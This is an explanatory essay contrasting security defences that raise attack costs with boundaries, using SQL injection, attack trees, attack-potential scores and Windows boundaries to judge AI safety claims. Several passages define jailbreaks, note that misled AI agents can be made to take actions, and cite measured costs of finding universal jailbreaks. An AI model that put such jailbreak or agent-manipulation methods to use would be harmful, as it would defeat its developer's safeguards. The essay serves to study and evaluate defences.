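# Defences that raise the cost of an attack, defences that set a boundary, and what each supports in a safety claim

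## Attacks, defences and safety claims

Computer security aims to stop people from using a computer system in ways its owner has not allowed. Its defences are of two broad kinds. Some make an attack slower or more expensive, so that fewer people attempt it and fewer succeed. Others rule out a class of attacks, whatever the attacker spends, as long as certain assumptions about the system hold. Software engineers have worked with both kinds for half a century. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now depend on both too, and the difference affects what they can truthfully promise about the systems they release.

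### Terms

An attacker is anyone who tries to make a system do something its owner means to prevent. This could be a bored student, a gang after customer records or a foreign intelligence service. A defence that stops the student may barely delay the intelligence service, so calling a system "secure" means very little without describing the attacker. Engineers therefore begin with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can reach, know and spend, and what they want.

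A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working attack built on a flaw. Turning a flaw into an exploit can take weeks of skilled work or hardly any, and some defences only make this step harder, leaving the flaw in place. A control is any measure meant to stop an attack or limit the damage, from a lock on the server-room door to a program that scans incoming mail. The cost of attack is everything an attacker must spend or risk to succeed, including money, time, skill, computing, access and the chance of getting caught.

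A language model is a program that writes answers, essays and computer code by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment from the text so far. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to search the web, run programs or send e-mail, and that chooses its own next steps towards a goal someone has set. An attacker who misleads an agent may therefore get it to take actions, not just produce text as a plain chatbot would.

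A safety claim is a developer's statement that a given harm will not happen, or is unlikely, under stated conditions. A serious claim rests on a safety case, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. Developers and regulators can use a safety case to decide whether to release a system. The argument may depend largely on defences. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Once a developer can no longer say that a model is incapable of a harm, the safety claim can be no more reliable than the controls around the model.

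### One web form, two defences

Suppose a bank's website has a box for the customer's name and displays the matching account balance. The balances sit in a database, and the website's program talks to the database in SQL, a language of commands for storing and fetching records. The careless way to write the program is to glue whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a command. In a lightly adapted form of an example from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers from a non-profit foundation, it looks like this:

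```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + typed_text + "'"
```

If the visitor types "Maria", the database fetches Maria's balance. But the database receives a single string of characters, with nothing to mark which parts came from the programmer and which from the visitor. A visitor who types a name followed by a fragment of SQL has written part of the command, and the database carries it out. This attack, called SQL injection, can let an attacker read every record in the database or change the records.

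One defence is a filter that inspects the typed text before the program glues it into the query, and strips out or rejects anything that looks like SQL, such as certain command words or quotation marks. This stops the attacks that the filter's programmer thought of. However, SQL allows many ways of writing the same thing, and database products differ in the details, so an attacker whose first attempt fails can rephrase it and try again. The filter also cannot block everything suspicious, because legitimate input, such as the name O'Brien, can contain a quotation mark. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software makers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, calls such techniques "brittle" and hard to enforce at scale, and says that attackers frequently get round them. OWASP strongly discourages escaping, a related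 technique that marks special characters as harmless instead of removing them, and will not guarantee that it stops every injection.

The other defence is a parameterised query:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

Here the programmer fixes the whole command in advance, with a question mark where the name belongs. The program then passes the typed text separately, as a value to compare with the names in the table. If the text contains SQL, the database looks for a customer whose name is that entire string, and normally finds no match.

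Rephrasing is useless against a parameterised query, because the role of the text depends on the route by which it reached the database, and no choice of words changes the route. The filter's verdict, by contrast, depends on what the text looks like, which the attacker controls completely. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction, whatever it contains, and argues that language models have no such separation inside a prompt.

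The filter is a cost-raising defence, a control that makes attacks more costly but that enough effort, luck or skill can overcome even when it works as designed. A filter with no faults will therefore still let some attacks through. The parameterised query is a boundary, a control meant to stop every attack in a stated class, whatever resources the attacker has, as long as its stated assumptions hold. Engineers use these terms less consistently. *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, recounts that some say "trust boundary" where Microsoft, in its published criteria, says "security boundary".

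Both qualifications in the definition of a boundary matter, starting with the stated class. A parameterised query keeps typed text from becoming a command, but it does not stop a visitor from typing a neighbour's name and reading the neighbour's balance. OWASP warns of this kind of abuse, in which the attacker submits a legal value that they have no right to use. Stopping it takes a different control that checks who is asking.

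A boundary's assumptions are the facts about hardware, code, keys, configuration and people on which it depends. The bank's programmers must have written every query with parameters, and the database software must keep commands and values apart. The components that must work correctly for a boundary to hold are its trusted base. A programmer cannot pass a table name or sort order as a parameter, so those need separate handling. OWASP also cautions against procedures stored inside the database that build commands by joining text together.

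In practice, the assumptions behind parameterised queries seem to fail long before the mechanism does. MySQL, a database product, introduced the technique in 2004. Twenty years later, CISA and the FBI issued their alert because attackers had used SQL injection against a file-transfer product and hit thousands of organisations. David C reports that the flaw is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches pushed the industry towards better defaults. His account is compatible with the alert. The agencies blame developers who went on mixing user text into their commands, and they describe no attacker who got past a parameterised query. They therefore recommend that software makers enforce the technique across all their applications, with code libraries that make it the default and a check on each change before it goes in.

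*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction. It separates controls that "preclude" an attack, so that it has no impact, from those that "impede" it, for instance by forcing the attacker to spend more. The match is loose, because NIST sorts controls by their intended effect and not by what it would take to defeat them. Its example of a control that makes an attack fail outright is to vary critical software slightly from one copy to the next, which a patient attacker might well overcome. The guide also rightly cautions that no effect is ever complete, even one with a name like "negate". Boundaries in real systems can fail too, but the distinction still holds, because a boundary fails only if one of its assumptions is false, while a defence that only raises the cost, such as a filter, can be defeated by an attacker who keeps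 trying.

### Work factor and complete mediation

Both ideas appear in a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Many users then commonly shared one large computer, and the problem was to keep them out of each other's files. The tutorial sets out eight design principles for such machines and adds two principles from locks and safes that Saltzer and Schroeder thought applied "only imperfectly" to computers.

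One of the two additions is the work factor. The designer compares the cost of getting round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their illustration is a password of four letters. There are 26 choices for each letter, so the number of possible passwords is

26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 26⁴ = 456,976.

An attacker who must type each guess at a terminal, at one every five seconds, needs about 26 days without sleep to try every four-letter password. Saltzer and Schroeder allow that such a password might be adequate against that attacker. A computer that tries a million passwords a second gets through them all in less than half a second. The strength of a password therefore depends on the attacker as well as the password, and the same is true of cost-raising defences generally.

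Complete mediation is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight main design principles, and they call it "the primary underpinning of the protection system". The system must check every access to every object for authority, including during startup, shutdown, crash recovery and repair. Designers also need a foolproof way to identify who made each request, and should be sceptical of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the person's rights may have changed.

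The paper illustrates this with a hardware example. Each program gets a stretch of memory defined by its starting point, called the base, and its length, called the bound. A program with base 5,000 and bound 1,000 can use the thousand locations starting at number 5,000. A circuit on the path to the memory checks every reference against those two numbers and refuses any that falls outside the stretch. Enough guesses will eventually find any password, but a program gains nothing by trying more forbidden addresses, because the circuit refuses every one.

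A program that could change its own base and bound could escape the restriction, so the hardware lets only one program, the supervisor, load them. A further mechanism protects the marker that identifies the supervisor. Saltzer and Schroeder note that if the supervisor makes a mistake, a program may end up with the wrong base and bound. The circuit would then enforce the wrong limits. The supervisor and the hardware together are the trusted base of this boundary.

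Fail-safe defaults, another principle from the same list, helps explain why the web filter is hard to rely on. Under this principle, designers deny access by default and grant permissions, rather than allow access by default and list exclusions. A mistake in the permissions tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains. A filter that lists bad phrases relies on exclusions instead, so a mistake in it tends to let somebody in, and nobody may notice.

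The paper notes that the work factor cannot be calculated for many computer protection mechanisms, because defeating them by systematic attack "may be logically impossible". The memory circuit is an example, since it gives an attacker no list of guesses to work through. An attacker can only get around it, by waiting for the hardware to fail by accident or by searching for an error in how it was built, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that takes. In the terms used here, the work factor measures cost-raising defences. It does not apply to the mechanism of a boundary, and the chance that a boundary's assumptions are false is hard to measure in this way. The paper also warns, and the point still holds, that attention to protection mechanisms alone, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, may produce "false confidence in the system as a whole".

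The two principles have not fared as Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that most practitioners had embraced the work factor, which drives the demand for longer passwords and larger encryption keys, and that experience had let them apply it to many other kinds of attack. Part of the old objection still holds, since he noted that the effort of guessing a key often can't be compared directly with the effort of scanning a network for a vulnerable machine. He called complete mediation "sensible but obsolete". In a modern network, firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products each make part of the decision, and no single device has enough information to recognise every malicious e-mail.

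That verdict is too sweeping for the inside of a single machine or program, where one check on every path is often still practical, but the limit it describes is real. A circuit can check whether 7,312 lies between two numbers, but deciding whether a message is malicious takes judgement. Where no available check can settle the question, the defender usually has to rely on making attacks harder. Much of the difficulty in defending AI systems is of this kind.

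### Two kinds of promise

The bank could hire five testers to attack its filter for two weeks. If none of them got through, it could claim that attackers of similar skill and patience will probably fail, but it could not say much about an attacker who has ten times the patience or who automates the rephrasing. For the parameterised query, the bank could make a different kind of claim, that no text typed into this box can alter the command, provided that every query in the application follows the pattern and the database software works as documented. The evidence for this claim comes mainly from reading the code, and two more weeks of failed attacks would add little to it.

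The two promises also weaken or fail for different reasons. A promise that an attack takes a lot of effort weakens whenever that effort falls, even if the bank's system doesn't change. A promise that a boundary holds can survive a thousandfold drop in effort, but it fails if a programmer adds one query in the old style. A reader of a safety claim therefore needs to know which kind of defence supports it. A developer who tests a filter for a month and then announces that no jailbreak works on its model is claiming a boundary, but the test is only evidence that jailbreaks take effort.

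## How a defence raises the cost of an attack

To claim that an attack takes a lot of effort, a designer has to estimate that effort. Saltzer and Schroeder could calculate it from the length of a password and the speed of a typist. Few defences allow such a direct calculation, so designers usually split the effort into parts and estimate each one.

An attacker first has to study the system to find a flaw. Building a working attack from that flaw is a separate job, often for someone with different skills. The attacker then needs computing power, accounts or physical access to run it, sometimes thousands of times, and each run carries some risk of being detected. Different defences affect different parts of this process. A limit on login attempts makes an attack slower to run but no harder to invent, whereas an alarm mostly raises the risk of getting caught.

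Reducing one part of a cost may barely reduce the total. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) calculate the cost of finding a software flaw with a language model by dividing the cost of generating and checking reports by the number of reports that prove genuine. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports at $2 each, checking each one takes $30 of an engineer's time, and 5% are genuine. Each real flaw then costs $32,000 / 50 = $640. If the model became free, the figure would fall only to $600.

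### Repeated attempts

Take the bank's filter again. Suppose that each attempt to get past it costs the attacker an amount c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. The attacker pays c for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with the same expected spending ahead. If E is the expected spending up to the first success, then

E = c + (1 − p) × E, which gives E = c / p.

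At $0.50 an attempt and a 1% chance of success, the expected cost is $0.50 / 0.01 = $50. Luck spreads the actual bills widely around that average. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

because the attacker comes away with nothing only if all n attempts fail. For the same filter:

| Attempts | Spending | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 1% |
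| 69 | $34.50 | 50% |
| 100 | $50 | 63% |
| 299 | $149.50 | 95% |

A filter that blocks 99% of attempts will stop nearly everyone who tries once, but a patient attacker with a simple program can get past it for about $50. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents that attack and defend computer systems, similarly reports results by budget, counting a task as solved at a given budget only if the agent stayed within it.

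The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than c/p suggests, while one who has run out of ideas will do worse, since the three-hundredth rephrasing may have no chance of working.

Detection can also change the result. Suppose the bank notices 2% of failed attempts. If it merely closes the account that the attacker used, and a new account costs $5, the expected cost rises from $50 to about $60. If the bank can stop the attacker for good, money no longer settles the matter. With d for the chance of detection after a failure, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is

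p / (p + (1 − p) × d) = 0.01 / 0.0298,

or about one in three, however much the attacker is willing to spend. An alarm is therefore worth far more against someone who cannot come back under another name.

So far there has been one target. Let F be the cost of finding and building a method, m the cost of running it against one target, and N the number of targets. The cost per target is then

F/N + m.

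Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, writes that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, as long as the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. For example, if a way round a popular filter costs $20,000 to develop and $2 to use, an attack on one bank costs $20,002, but spreading the development cost over 10,000 websites reduces the cost of each attack to $4.

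Defenders can therefore work on N as well as on F and m. The NIST guide gives the example of varying critical software between copies, so that a method built for one copy may fail on others. Fixing a flaw soon after attackers first use it has a similar effect. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the EU cybersecurity agency's rulebook for testing chip cards, gives another example. If each card holds only its own keys, and the issuer cancels them within days of a reported loss, a thief who needs a week to extract them gains nothing. If all the cards share a key, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

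### Adding a second layer

Suppose the bank puts a second filter behind the first that also lets through 1% of attempts. If the filters' errors are independent, an attempt gets past both with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The expected cost of a successful attack is then $0.50 / 0.0001 = $5,000, a hundred times what it was.

This holds only if the attacker must beat both filters at once and learns nothing from a failure except that the attempt failed. If the website's error message reveals which filter blocked the input, the attacker can work on the first filter until something gets through, at an average cost of $50, then keep that solution and spend another $50 on the second, for a total of about $100. With k layers of this strength, the cost is c/pᵏ if the attacker must solve them together and k × c/p if the attacker can solve them one at a time. For three layers, that is $500,000 together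 or $150 one at a time.

Even the rise to $100 depends on the attacker needing a separate way past the second filter. If both filters share a weakness, an attack that exploits it gets past both, and the cost stays at $50.

A combination lock is much harder to open by guessing if it does not reveal which numbers are correct. A dial with 100 positions and a combination of three numbers gives 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations, but 300 tries would be enough if the lock revealed each correct number separately. Blaze (2004) explains in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* that small manufacturing imperfections make some real locks leak information about their internal state. The best class of American safe lock is meant to withstand for at least twenty hours an expert who exploits such leaks, but most commercial safes have a lock from a lower class. There are also often fewer than a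 million combinations to try in practice, because many dials accept a number that is slightly off and some makers advise customers to avoid combinations that do not look random. Blaze calculates that these two factors leave only 22,330 recommended combinations on some locks.

A defender can partly test the independence assumption. Of 10,000 varied attempts, about 100 should pass each filter on its own and, if the filters are independent, about one should pass both. If 40 pass both, the filters share weaknesses, and the expected cost is $0.50 / 0.004 = $125. But results from a fixed set of inputs are weak evidence about an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Even if two filters look independent in the sample, such an attacker may still defeat them one at a time. A better test is to have skilled people attack each layer alone and then try to combine what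 they found.

Layers are therefore most useful when they differ in kind, when the system gives the same response whichever layer blocked an attempt, and when attackers cannot practise on one layer in isolation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends several layers for AI models and compares them to an aircraft designed to land safely with one engine out. The recommendation is sound, but the comparison overstates the protection that layers give. Engines mostly fail by accident, whereas attackers deliberately search for a way past every layer.

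### Attack trees

An attacker can break most systems by several routes, and the cost of breaking a system is the cost of the cheapest route. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) popularised drawing these routes as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below, each of which may split further. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, traces them to Weiss's "threat logic trees" of 1991 and suggests that the approach developed from fault trees, which safety engineers use to work out how component failures combine to cause an accident.

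Schneier's main example is opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. To learn the combination, the attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner, for instance by bribery, threats or eavesdropping. Each of these choices is what Schneier calls an OR node, where any one branch is enough. Eavesdropping is an AND node, where every branch is necessary, because the attacker must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

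He first labels each of the lowest points possible or impossible, and then labels the same tree in dollars. The labels combine on the way up as follows:

| | Possible or impossible | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| OR node | Possible if any branch is possible | Cost of the cheapest branch |
| AND node | Possible only if every branch is possible | Sum of all the branches |

Eavesdropping requires both listening in and prompting the owner, so if listening in costs $15,000 and prompting the owner costs $50,000, the attack costs $65,000. If prompting the owner is impossible, eavesdropping is impossible too, however little it costs to listen in.

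The two labellings match the two kinds of defence. A boundary, while its assumptions hold, makes a branch impossible, which closes any route that needs that branch. A cost-raising defence makes a branch more expensive but leaves the route open. In both cases the attacker can still turn to another branch of an OR node. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person better, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threats are now cheaper, and the last $20,000 of the increase adds no protection.

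His second tree concerns PGP, a program that encrypts e-mail. Users worried about whether their encryption keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. The tree shows that key length hardly matters while an attacker can record the victim's keystrokes or tamper with the program on the victim's computer. Breach statistics likewise show attackers using several ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 20% of breaches, abusing login credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. They conclude that making flaws cheaper to find does not directly make attackers more capable, because attackers already use whichever path is cheapest.

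When the branches of an AND node are layers of defence, adding their costs assumes that the attacker can complete each step separately and that each completed step stays done, as in the $100 case above. If the attacker must get past two filters at once, without separate feedback from each, the designer should treat the pair as a single step costing $5,000.

A tree also includes only the attacks its author thought of. Schneier advises having someone else extend it, perhaps over several months, and concedes that it is always possible to forget an attack. A forgotten attack under an OR node can make the true cost lower than the tree's estimate, but never higher. The labels also depend on the attacker. Schneier notes that bored graduate students rarely resort to blackmail, while organised criminals may accept the risk of jail. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a book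 about server security, points out that its dollar figures assume an attacker who hires help. Hours may be a better label for a skilled attacker working alone.

### Minutes and points

Safe makers have measured resistance to attack for much longer than software engineers have. Testers attack a sample safe in a laboratory with the best commercially available tools, and the number of minutes they need becomes the rating. According to Blaze, the best American commercial ratings are only 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The US government's ratings against forced attack are either ten minutes or zero, although even a container rated at zero may take an hour or more to open in the field.

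Short ratings are useful because guards and alarms also protect the safe. If the safe resists a drill for 30 minutes, and the guards and alarms ensure that nobody with a drill has longer than that unsupervised, the contents are secure against that attack. Blaze observes that designers of computer systems generally have no such figure for the resources needed to defeat a mechanism, and that they tend to treat a system as secure only if an attack is utterly infeasible.

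The closest equivalent for security products is the attack-potential score. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual for an international standard under which laboratories test such products, awards points for what an attack requires:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day or less) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
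| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (known to a few insiders) |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (a month or more, or at least 100 samples) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-made kinds) |

The evaluator adds the points. A total of 0 to 9 means an attacker of "Basic" potential could carry out the attack. The next bands are "Enhanced-Basic" (10–13), "Moderate" (14–19) and "High" (20–24), and a total of 25 or more is beyond "High". A product fails its evaluation if testers find an attack within reach of the attackers it is supposed to resist.

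Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) two weeks (2) and requires restricted documents (3), specialised equipment (4) and a few weeks' access (4). The attack scores 19, at the top of "Moderate". If someone then publishes a free tool that lets a layman do the same in an afternoon on an ordinary computer, the score falls to 1, a single point for access.

The manual gives the example of a system that lets users choose PINs of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. If users choose the minimum length, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 PINs, less 14 runs, which leaves 5,026. A lockout limits the attacker to 60 guesses an hour. An attacker who never repeats a guess needs 2,513 on average, half of what 1/p would give, and so succeeds in about 42 hours. The manual scores this attack at 1 point. Its table seems to require at least one more for access to a terminal,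 but either way the PIN is at the bottom of the scale.

Detection affects the score by limiting how long an attacker has access. If an attack takes two weeks, but patrols would discover the attacker sooner or the system changes the key every week, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible in that setting.

Under ENISA's rulebook for chip cards, an evaluator scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card from written instructions. The two scores roughly correspond to F and m. Repetition counts for more, so an attack that takes between a week and a month earns 3 points for time when it is first developed and 6 when it is repeated. If the first attacker extracts a master key shared by every card, repetition earns no points. The evaluator then adds the two scores, so the total does not reflect how many cards the attacker could break.

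Points from different scales cannot be compared. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, every known attack on a product must score at least 25 points on the general scale for the product to count as resisting an attacker of "High" potential, but a chip card needs 31 on its own scale. Common Criteria states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and that several flaws that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit in combination. The score is best read as an agreed ranking, since 20 points may not represent twice the effort of 10.

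### Prices and rewards

Money would be a more natural unit, and some attacks have a market price. Brokers buy working exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. Pesoli and colleagues report that in 2024 one broker, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million for an exploit against the iPhone and up to $3 million for one against the Chrome browser. They also cite reporting that prices had multiplied as manufacturers strengthened their products, which is the effect that defences should have if they raise the cost of an attack.

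These prices are an uncertain guide to cost. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks brokers' price lists sixth among eight kinds of evidence, below press reports with anonymous sources, because the lists show offers, not sales. Offers also vary with the buyer. SecurityWeek reported that the broker Operation Zero was offering $20 million for phone exploits when two competitors' public lists went no higher than $2.5 million and $3 million. Operation Zero's chief executive thought the competitors were probably paying more than they advertised. Pesoli and colleagues add that a price reflects scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and the available substitutes as well as the cost of production. So if flaws become cheaper to find, the price of a finished exploit need not fall equally.

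Schechter proposed using prices more deliberately. He defines the "cost to break" of a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. If a company offers a reward and somebody sells it a working exploit, the cost to break was no higher than the reward, since a criminal could have bought the same exploit at that price. If the company keeps the reward open, fixes every reported flaw, and the reports stop, the cost is presumably at least the reward. The company can avoid overpaying by starting low and raising the reward gradually, since a tester who holds out for more risks losing the sale to someone else.

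Apple (2025) runs a large programme of this kind, with a top reward of $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses, for a chain of exploits comparable to the spyware sold to governments. It also offers $100,000 for a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the Mac's main check on outside software, that needs no action by the user. Apple says that nobody has ever reported one, though Gatekeeper has been in the programme since 2020. This is evidence that a bypass is hard to find, but it doesn't show that one costs $100,000, because the new reward had not yet taken effect when Apple wrote, and someone with a bypass might be able to sell it for more elsewhere.

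Researchers now make similar cost estimates for AI models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, cost about $58 for one leading model and $278 for another. They found none for two other models, so they could give only a statistical lower bound on the cost for those.

### Upper bounds and motives

A successful attack shows only that the cost was no higher than what the attacker spent, and someone else may later do it for less. Blaze makes the same point about safes, whose ratings hold as minimums only if nobody invents a better tool. An upper bound is enough for some decisions. For example, a bank that learns of a $58 attack on its filter does not need to know whether $40 would have been enough.

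A claim that a defence is strong needs a lower bound on the cost of an attack, which has to come from failed attempts. The formula for repeated attempts gives such a bound. If each attempt had at least a 1% chance of success, 299 failures in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. A tester who has failed 299 times at $0.50 an attempt can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the expected cost of that kind of attack is above $50. Ten times as many failures would support a bound of about $500. However, as with the bank's five testers, no number of failures is good evidence about an attacker with a different method.

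The other difficulty is that not every attacker weighs cost against profit. Allodi (2018), who infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market to study attackers' economic decisions, wrote that the factors behind them remained unclear and unquantified, even though these attackers were in business for money. Common Criteria says that, except at the extremes, it is hard to derive the probability of an attack from an attacker's motivation. Schneier's terrorists are willing to die for their goal, so they will not be deterred if breaking into the safe costs more than its contents are worth.

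Cost still limits what such people can do. Someone with a grievance and $500 cannot buy a $5,000 attack. A well-funded attacker can, but may have to choose targets. Apple says that the only system-level attacks on iPhones it observes in the wild come from spyware that costs millions of dollars to develop, and that the spyware's customers use it against very few people. That cost helps protect everyone else, but not a journalist who is among the targets. For an attacker who needs to succeed only once, N is 1 and F cannot be spread. The defender should then compare the whole of F + m with the attacker's budget, not with the value of what the attacker could steal.

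## What a security boundary is and how one fails

A claim about a boundary leaves out the attacker's budget altogether. It has this form:

for every attacker in class A, if assumptions S hold, event E does not occur.

For the bank's parameterised query, A is everyone who can type into the box, and E is typed text changing the command. S covers the assumptions about the bank's code and its database software. The definition of class A can restrict where attackers start, such as whether they already have an account, but not how much money, patience or skill they have.

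If someone in class A does bring about E, at least one of the assumptions must have been false. The chance of E therefore cannot be greater than the chance that some assumption is false:

P(E) ≤ P(S is false).

Suppose a boundary depends on ten assumptions, and engineers judge each 99% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is at most 10 × 1% = 10%, so the chance of a breach is also at most 10%, whether the attacker tries once or a billion times. Against the bank's filter, by contrast, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows.

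However, the 10% is only as reliable as the engineers' judgement, because they can rarely measure how likely an assumption is to be true. The sum also leaves out any assumption they overlooked.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who wrote their own programs. Its advisers found that no commercial system could keep a malicious user away from the secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the remedy they proposed, the reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is in effect a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted actions in the cells.

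Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can switch it off. It must run on every attempt. Any program that skips the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

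A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own stretch of memory, much like the circuit that Saltzer and Schroeder later described. But a program that needed to read a file or print had to call the operating system, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the reference monitor, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. On tampering, Anderson pointed out that several teams of testers had already broken in.

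He considered such tests weak evidence of security. If a team fails to break in, he wrote, one can say only that "the security state of the system is unknown". Repeated failures can support a lower bound on the cost of one kind of attack, but a claim about every attacker in a class also covers methods the testers never thought of.

The reference monitor provides security only if the system identifies its users correctly, guards keep intruders away from the machine, and the lines to users' terminals are protected. The hardware must also work, although Anderson judged from experience with large shared computers that hardware faults had seldom mattered for security. He was more worried about the people who write and maintain the operating system, any of whom could leave a hidden way in.

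### Microsoft's boundaries for Windows

Windows is far too large to meet Anderson's third requirement, but it relies on boundaries throughout. Microsoft lists them in its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in May 2026, which tells outside researchers how the company will treat the flaws they report. Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between the code and data of parts of a system that have different levels of trust.

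The list names ten boundaries. One surrounds the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and every other program. Others separate one user from another, a website from the rest of the computer, and one virtual machine from the next. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and cloud companies run many of them, for different customers, on a single physical machine. The criteria also cover several kinds of component that are not boundaries:

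| Category | Example | Microsoft's position | Security update for a serious breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Kernel | A process without administrator rights cannot read or change the kernel | Intended |
| Boundary | Virtual machine | One virtual machine cannot read or change another without authorisation | Intended |
| Security feature | BitLocker disk encryption | Nobody can obtain the encrypted data while the device is off | Intended |
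| Non-boundary | Administrator to kernel | Administrators already control the device's security | Not by default |
| Defence in depth | User Account Control | Prevents system-wide changes without an administrator's consent | Not by default |
| Defence in depth | Data Execution Prevention | An attacker cannot run code from memory reserved for data | Not by default |

When somebody reports a flaw, Microsoft asks whether it violates the goal of a boundary or security feature that the company has committed to defend, and whether it is severe enough. If both are true, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, it will by default only consider a fix for a later version of Windows, though it may make exceptions in the reporter's favour.

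The entry on administrators shows why class A matters. An administrator can switch off security features and uninstall updates, so Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted base. Someone who tricks an administrator into running a program that alters the kernel has therefore not crossed the kernel boundary as Microsoft defines it. The claim "Windows protects its kernel" holds only for attackers who cannot run code as an administrator.

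A designer can sometimes bring administrators back into class A by relying on a different trusted base. The May 2026 revision added a feature that keeps cryptographic keys in an area isolated from the ordinary kernel. The stated goal is to stop even an attacker with administrator rights from copying a key out. Containers, which package programs so that several can share one kernel, involve the same choice. Microsoft says its ordinary Windows Server Containers are not meant to separate customers who may attack one another, and for that purpose it directs customers to a version that runs each container in a virtual machine.

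Defence-in-depth features, which Microsoft also calls mitigations, give some protection but "may have by design limitations" that keep them from stopping a threat completely. Microsoft's list includes address randomisation, which makes memory locations hard to predict. Microsoft argues that bypassing one of these features poses no direct risk on its own, because the attacker also needs a flaw in a boundary or some other way in, such as deceiving the user. In an attack tree, the bypass is one branch of an AND node.

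Microsoft treats a bypass of a security boundary as a fault in its product, and a bypass of a mitigation as something to expect. A feature's stated goal alone doesn't show which kind it is. "An attacker cannot execute code from non-executable memory" sounds as absolute as anything Microsoft writes about the kernel, but it describes a mitigation.

Critics dislike making a boundary depend on a company's promise. The Shostack + Friends Blog quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, who defines a boundary abstractly as a wall that code and data cannot pass unless a security policy authorises it. It also quotes Crispin Cowan, who says that in practice Microsoft uses the term for a boundary it has robustly defended over a long period. The blog argues that companies should instead commit to every boundary they define, and publicly abandon any that turn out to be no good.

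Microsoft originally planned to make User Account Control, which asks for consent before a program changes the whole system, a security boundary. It dropped that claim before release, after an internal team showed that nobody could defend the boundary. It kept the feature, which still helped to reduce the number of applications running with administrator rights. A company's promise to fix breaches shows customers which failures it accepts as its own, though it isn't evidence that the boundary holds. Withdrawing the promise signals that customers should stop relying on the feature.

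### What a proof adds

Testing can rarely cover every case. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to try them all. In formal verification, engineers write a specification, which states in logic what the program must do, and then prove that the program meets it for every input. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

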